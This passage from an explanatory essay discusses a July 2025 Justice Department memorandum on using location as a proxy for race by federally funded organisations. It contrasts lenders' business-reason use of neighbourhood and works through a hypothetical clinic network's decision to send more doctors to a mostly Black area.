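Using location to help a racial group has also become legally risky. A July 2025 Justice Department memorandum for organisations that receive federal funds treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation chose it because it tracks race. One of its examples is recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial make-up. The memorandum is not legally binding, as DLA Piper's *DOJ memo provides guidance on prohibited discrimination practices for federal contractors* (2025) notes, but organisations could lose their grants over the practices it lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *Understanding DOJ's New Guidance on Unlawful Discriminatory Practices*.

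Under both the executive order and the memorandum, whether a decision-maker may use neighbourhood depends on motive. A lender may use it for business reasons even if most of the harm falls on Black applicants, while a publicly funded body may not use it as a stand-in for race, even to reduce a racial gap. Supporters see one principle in both documents, that nobody should make decisions because of race. A critic could answer that this principle makes it easier to perpetuate the effects of segregation than to undo them.

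The clinic network could still send more doctors to North. Raising North's rate from 50% to 80% would bring care to 54 more people, 48 of them Black and 6 white, and would close the racial gap. The network would probably be safe under the memorandum if its records show that it chose North because half of the people in need there were going without care, but probably not if they show that it chose North because 80% of the residents are Black.
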